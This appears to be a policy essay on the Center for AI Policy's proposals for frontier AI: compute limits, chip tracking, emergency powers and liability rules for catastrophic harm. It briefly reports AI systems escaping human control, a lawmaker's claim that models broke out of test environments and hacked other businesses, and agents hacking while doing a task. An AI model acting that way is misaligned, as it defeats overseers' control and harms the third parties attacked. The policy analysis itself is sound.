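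Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, proposed avoiding the jump by raising compute limits gradually and testing the models trained at each step. This seems like a good answer if the regulator can enforce the limits and trust the tests. Colbourn also doubted that anyone was seriously proposing a pause with a fixed end date.

Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that even a pause does not stop capabilities from advancing. A fixed compute limit has the same weakness here as in licensing, so a long pause would need a cap that falls over time, much like the one in Larsen's toy model. Even then, people could find better ways to use existing models.

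### What if other countries keep building?

Larsen listed foreign development among the objections to his plan and conceded that domestic regulation would not be enough in the long run. He thought the United States could still begin alone because it had a substantial lead and the West controlled most of the supply chain for advanced chips. Other countries could adopt similar rules as they approached the danger threshold.

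Larsen's "IAEA for AI" would keep the cap on unmonitored compute below the level considered dangerous, and national regulators would apply its standards to developers. Its safety research might include a joint laboratory modeled on the physics center CERN, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification), and work on emulating whole brains. Larsen admitted that the institution would struggle to recruit people who could tell which of these projects were promising.

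In an October paper, the Center for AI Policy suggested a more modest start, a "Global AI Security Forum" led by the United States. It also praised export controls for maintaining American dominance in AI, which is a poor way to open negotiations with China. Larsen wanted export controls that would stop uncooperative countries from making advanced chips as well as importing them. Such controls would give governments a reason to sign an agreement, but also a reason to build their own chip industries in case the agreement fails.

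In 2025, Green-Lowe gave CAIP's fullest reply to the China objection. He argued that both countries lose if either builds a misaligned superintelligence, so neither gains by being reckless. He thought there was a moderate chance that China would see this and act responsibly. American caution would be a mistake, in his view, only if reckless development produced an aligned AI anyway and China was so close behind that the United States would lose its lead by testing for three extra weeks. He considered that combination very unlikely.

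The argument is reasonable for a three-week audit. It is much weaker for a moratorium that lasts until someone can show that advanced AI is safe, which might take years. It also does not account for systems that fall short of superintelligence but still give a country a military advantage. For a long halt, CAIP needed either an agreement or very effective export controls, and chips get past the controls. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) complains that the United States has no idea where its advanced chips end up.

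### The bills of 2024 and 2025

The 2024 model bill turned the vaguely worded 2023 proposals into legal powers. According to thezvi's summary, developers of high-concern systems would need a permit for a specific collection of hardware, and a new permit if they substantially changed or expanded it. The regulator would consider how well developers knew their customers and protected the hardware from hackers and thieves.

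The bill also added one of the missing time limits by letting the President declare an AI emergency for up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it. During an emergency the government could suspend permits, seize a model's trained parameters, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. Anyone who ignored an emergency order despite being able to comply would risk 10 to 25 years in prison.

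Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, called the bill the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. He objected most to the agency's rulemaking powers. If the agency tightened a definition or a scoring criterion, a developer who thought the change unnecessary would face a very demanding test in court. A court could overturn the change only on clear and convincing evidence that overturning it would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

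The blogger disliked states of emergency but defended the emergency section, asking what critics would want a President to do about an imminent catastrophe. The blogger also suggested that the government already had such a power in practice. The federal interventions of summer 2026 lend that suggestion some support, although they concerned the release of models, not their training.

CAIP's 2025 bill was less demanding than its 2023 proposal, which called for reports from everyone in the chip trade. Green-Lowe said the bill would require reports from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter, along with security standards and customer checks at the largest data centers. Without such information, he argued, a government that decided on a moratorium would need at least several months to hire experts, agree on standards and find the relevant companies before it could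 tell any of them to stop. He still did not advocate a pause, partly because congressional staff responded to the idea with blank stares.

The emergency trigger was also narrower, allowing the government to act when a system was already causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. Green-Lowe had in mind crises that unfold over days or weeks, since Congress could legislate against slower ones and no government could react in time to the fastest. He argued that defining powers in advance would make officials less likely to hesitate or to overreact by nationalizing the whole industry. The Center for AI Policy added compensation for innocent parties, which the 2023 texts had not mentioned.

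### Chip tracking in late 2026

Some powers to track or restrict AI already existed. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) identified the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the law on international economic emergencies as particularly promising, but concluded that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. CAIP evidently agreed, since in October 2024 it supported a BIS plan to collect reports on advanced models and computing clusters and urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, according to *CAIP work*, the center's index of its publications.

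The tracking measure closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate would add it to the annual defense bill, along with two other bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. On 18 November, Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that negotiations were continuing and a final text was due in December.

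The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad or moved within a foreign country. The department could choose inspections, location checks by signal, or other methods. In a signal check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Rehman objected to the long deadlines, and also to merely "periodic" inspections, because a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would also let the department require companies to tell BIS when these checks fail.

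The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill and no written record of what Nvidia told him, although Nvidia had already announced a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips were in.

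Even if the act passes, it will not create the registry CAIP proposed, because it covers chips abroad but not those in American data centers. It also will not create a way to shut chips down. *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, stresses that nobody may read it as requiring a kill switch. The FRONTIER Act would set up a public register, but *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as a list of large frontier developers and their owners. Officials would know whom to call in an emergency, but not how many chips each company had or where they were.

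The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, comes closest to the brakes Larsen wanted. A limit on growth could also prevent the jump he feared after a pause, much as Colbourn's gradual increases would. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at the rates in Larsen's toy model, the safety margin shrinks about thirtyfold in that time.

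## Liability for severe harms

Liability takes effect after harm occurs, when injured people sue for compensation. It can prevent harm only if developers consider the risk of a lawsuit beforehand.

### Negligence and CAIP's three changes

In American law, an accident victim who sues usually has to prove negligence, which has four elements. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty to be reasonably careful, and that the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of caution a reasonable person or company would have shown. The victim must also show that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm amounted to real damage, such as an injury or a ruined building. A victim who cannot prove all four elements bears the loss.

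In August 2023, Larsen asked only for "strict liability for extreme model harms". The more detailed October answer to Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed three changes to the ordinary liability rule.

The first was an explicit duty of care. The Center for AI Policy complained that most states decide whether a company owes a duty to the public by weighing many factors, with results that are hard to predict. It wanted the law to say that anyone working on advanced general-purpose AI must be careful not to harm the public. Victims would still have to prove the other three elements. (CAIP added that developers who do harm the public must pay damages. Read literally, that is liability without fault from the first dollar, but CAIP presumably meant careless harm, or its third change would be unnecessary.)

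CAIP also proposed joint and several liability for tangible harm. Under this rule, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties, who can then try to recover a share from the others. CAIP had in mind cases where malicious users could not afford to pay for the harm they caused.

The Center for AI Policy's third proposal was strict liability for developers whose models cause more than $100 million in tangible damage, such as deaths, injuries, and destroyed property. Victims would have to show that the model caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

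Suppose a user with $1 million in assets misuses a model and causes $150 million of damage. If the developer was careless, suppose a court puts 80% of the blame on the user and 20% on the developer. In a state that divides damages by blame, the developer owes $30 million and the user owes $120 million. The user can pay only $1 million, so the victims are left $119 million short. Joint and several liability lets them collect that money from the developer too. If the developer was careful, joint and several liability doesn't help the victims, because it only increases what an already liable party owes, but strict liability still makes the developer pay.

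| Rule | Developer | Developer pays, $150 million case | Victims lose | Developer pays, $90 million case | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, divided by blame | Careless | $30 million | $119 million | $18 million | $71 million |
| Negligence, divided by blame | Careful | $0 | $149 million | $0 | $89 million |
| Negligence, joint and several | Careless | $149 million | $0 | $89 million | $0 |
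| Negligence, joint and several | Careful | $0 | $149 million | $0 | $89 million |
| CAIP's strict rule, joint and several | Careful | $149 million | $0 | $0 | $89 million |

The last row assumes that a court would treat both the model and the user as causes of the harm. A developer would surely argue that the user's deliberate crime was the real cause, and CAIP's text does not settle the point.

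Under CAIP's threshold, a careful developer pays nothing for $100 million of damage but apparently pays for all of it if the total is a dollar higher, so both sides would have good reason to fight over what each life and building was worth. CAIP also did not say whether 20 separate incidents of $10 million each would count together. A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, handles this better. Its threshold for property damage is $1 billion, ten times CAIP's figure, but it also covers any catastrophe that kills at least 100 people or seriously injures 500, and a court can count deaths without putting a dollar value on them. The bill also does not restrict the count to a single event.

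### The argument for strict liability

CAIP's reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. AI changes so fast that any specific standard of care may be obsolete within a few years.
2. A developer whose model causes more than $100 million in damage was probably careless.
3. Developers who expect to pay for damage will invest more in preventing it.
4. So above $100 million, victims should not have to prove carelessness.

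Negligence law can work without detailed AI safety procedures, which do go out of date. A court can ask what a reasonable developer would have done with the knowledge available at the time, and may find that a whole industry was careless. But it is hard to predict how courts will rule. Two weeks after CAIP's paper, Arnold (2023) told senators in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that existing law would work well in some respects but might produce inconsistent results, penalize the wrong actors and leave victims uncompensated.

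*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. This incentive to keep records would be weaker under strict liability, because even thorough records are no defense when fault is irrelevant.

The difficulty of proving fault is a better reason for strict liability than obsolete standards. In recommendations on a European liability law, the Future of Life Institute pointed out that providers of general-purpose AI know much more about their systems than the people those systems injure, who may be unable to get the evidence they need. This would be a problem even if the standard of care never changed.

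The second premise is the weakest. CAIP thought it "fair to assume that the developer was careless" after damage on this scale. But suppose 100 out of 1,000 developers are careless, and carelessness doubles the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. The careless developers would cause about 2 disasters and the careful ones about 9, so the assumption would usually be wrong. It would usually be right if carelessness made a disaster 20 times as likely, because the careless developers would then cause about 20.

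So the inference holds only if precautions work very well, and CAIP doubted that they did. If nobody has a reliable way to align advanced AI, careful developers can cause disasters too. Negligence cases usually examine how someone carried out an activity, and seldom whether they should have begun it, so a court might not treat building such a system as careless in itself.

Strict liability can be justified without inferring carelessness from the scale of the damage. If large damage did suggest carelessness, that would justify only a presumption, which a developer could rebut with evidence. An essay in the magazine Noema compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. People who do these things must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were, because the activities are dangerous even when done well. Somebody has to bear the cost of an accident that was nobody's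 fault, and it seems fairer to charge the party that chose to take the risk and hoped to profit from it. The Future of Life Institute makes this argument in its model bill, which declares the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the bill, developers could not defend themselves by saying that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

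A Rhode Island bill took an intermediate position, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. It would make a developer liable, even if the developer had taken considerable care, when its AI system injured someone other than the system's user through conduct that would be negligent or intentional if a human did it.

The third premise is sound for harms whose damages a developer can afford to pay. A company facing a 1% chance of a $150 million judgment should be willing to spend up to $1.5 million to eliminate that risk. In a commentary on California's attempt to regulate frontier AI, the Institute for Law & AI argued that liability without fault would get developers to ask what makes a system safe, while a rule based on safety plans might get them to ask only how to meet its formal requirements.

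The commentary calls the effect on innovation the strongest objection, and replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply is incomplete because developers do not capture all the benefits of their models, so one who had to pay for all the harm might hold back a model that was good for society overall. AEI, a free-market think tank, warns that special penalties for AI will deter people from using it and favor wealthy organizations over start-ups and nonprofits. Its examples include Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. CAIP's strict liability rule would rarely affect these uses, though its duty of care might.

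### Damage nobody can pay for

Deterrence fails when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, law professor Weil called such harms "practically non-compensable". Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a smaller disaster might still destroy the court system or kill so many people that no company or insurer could pay.

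Suppose a company can pay $20 billion, including its insurance, and its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the damage would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company's expected payment is only $2 million, because it can't pay more than $20 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $2 million on prevention, while society would want it to spend up to $1 billion. It also has no financial reason to care whether the disaster would kill one million people or ten million. This is a serious problem for CAIP, whose main worry was a catastrophe of this kind.

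The Noema essay proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a catastrophe, these damages would charge the developer for that risk. If the same model has a 10% chance of causing such an accident, punitive damages of $10 billion, which the company could afford, would raise its expected payment by $1 billion, the full expected harm.

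The method works only if warning accidents are much more common than catastrophes and courts can estimate the probability of something that has never happened. American law also limits the method. Punitive damages usually require malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the warning accident did $10 million of damage, the award in this example would be 1,000 times the compensation. Congress could change some of these rules, but CAIP's October paper did not ask it to.

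The October paper did not mention insurance either, but the 2024 model bill did. As thezvi reported with approval, the bill would have let the regulator require insurance as a condition of a permit and consider an applicant's plan for obtaining it. This would keep a start-up with no assets from ignoring the risk of a judgment it could never pay. An insurer also has reason to measure a developer's risk and charge more for dangerous behavior. However, in comments to California officials titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned that insurance probably would not work unless developers faced liability for harm. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If the customer is unlikely to owe anything, the policy is cheap and the insurer need not care how safe the model is.

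### Who is the developer of a modified model?

CAIP's paper would make "the original AI developer" share liability when a malicious user cannot pay. It does not discuss anyone who changes the model before the malicious user gets it, such as a hobbyist who removes the safety training from a company's open-weight model, which a criminal then uses to cause $150 million of damage.

If only the hobbyist counts as the developer, the victims will collect very little. If the company remains liable for every later version, it has to answer for changes it cannot control or even observe, and publishing open weights may become too risky. The Future of Life Institute tries to distinguish these cases in a separate model bill on product liability. The bill's statement of purpose treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party has "substantially altered" the model, but the institute's one-page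 summary requires the change to be both substantial and unforeseeable. Stripping the safety training from Llama 2 cost only $200, so a company that publishes a similar model can easily foresee that someone will do the same. The company might escape liability under the broader exception in the statement of purpose, but probably not under the summary's wording.

The summary combines joint and several liability with shares based on each party's contribution to the harm. The company would presumably have to pay first, then try to recover from the hobbyist. The product liability bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. The Institute for Law & AI has also recommended that Congress establish joint and several liability for AI harms and consider limits on such contracts.

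### Why CAIP wanted licensing as well

Licensing and liability make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A regulator can refuse to license a model that might kill a million people, whether or not the developer could pay the damages. If the regulator misses a flaw that the developer knows about, the possibility of a lawsuit still gives the developer a reason to fix it.

For this to work, a license cannot be a complete defense. It presumably would not be one under CAIP's strict liability rule for harms above $100 million, because a license is evidence of care and care would be irrelevant. Below that amount, a developer could use the license to argue that it had met the standard of care. A lax regulator would therefore weaken both licensing and liability for harms below $100 million.

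### Liability proposals after 2023

CAIP told the senators that liability was popular, citing a poll in which 73% of voters said AI companies should be liable for harms from technology they create and 11% said they should not. It did not name the pollster, but the figures match the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,118 voters online from 2 to 6 September 2023. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap, but the result is weak evidence of support for strict liability, since someone who wanted companies to be liable only for carelessness could also have answered yes.

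CAIP kept liability in its later bills. The 2024 bill's announcement listed civil liability reform, along with civil and criminal liability for breaking the rules or misusing AI systems. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) again listed civil liability reform. Neither announcement mentioned the $100 million threshold.

Congress has considered proposals both to limit and to expand AI developers' liability. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). The AI LEAD Act would instead treat AI systems as products. Government lawyers and private parties could sue over defective designs or missing warnings, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

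The duty of care has had more success than CAIP's strict rule, at least in drafts. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care in a bill that would also override state AI laws. For now, injured people rely mostly on existing law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI in August, with allegations that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths and mental distress.

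By the fall, the focus had moved to AI agents that cause harm on their own. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). On 7 October Representative Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service), which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

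The SAFE AI Act draft, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, has a similar aim. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called its liability rules "ambitious" because developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' earlier announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentioned only civil penalties, which normally go to the government rather than to victims. In it, Jacobs complained that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other businesses. She also said states could adopt stronger protections, which matters because most American liability law is state law.

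The draft's rule suits an agent that breaks into a company's network while doing a harmless task for its user. It seems less useful against a user with $1 million who causes $150 million of damage, because that user intended the harm. CAIP had designed joint and several liability for that situation.
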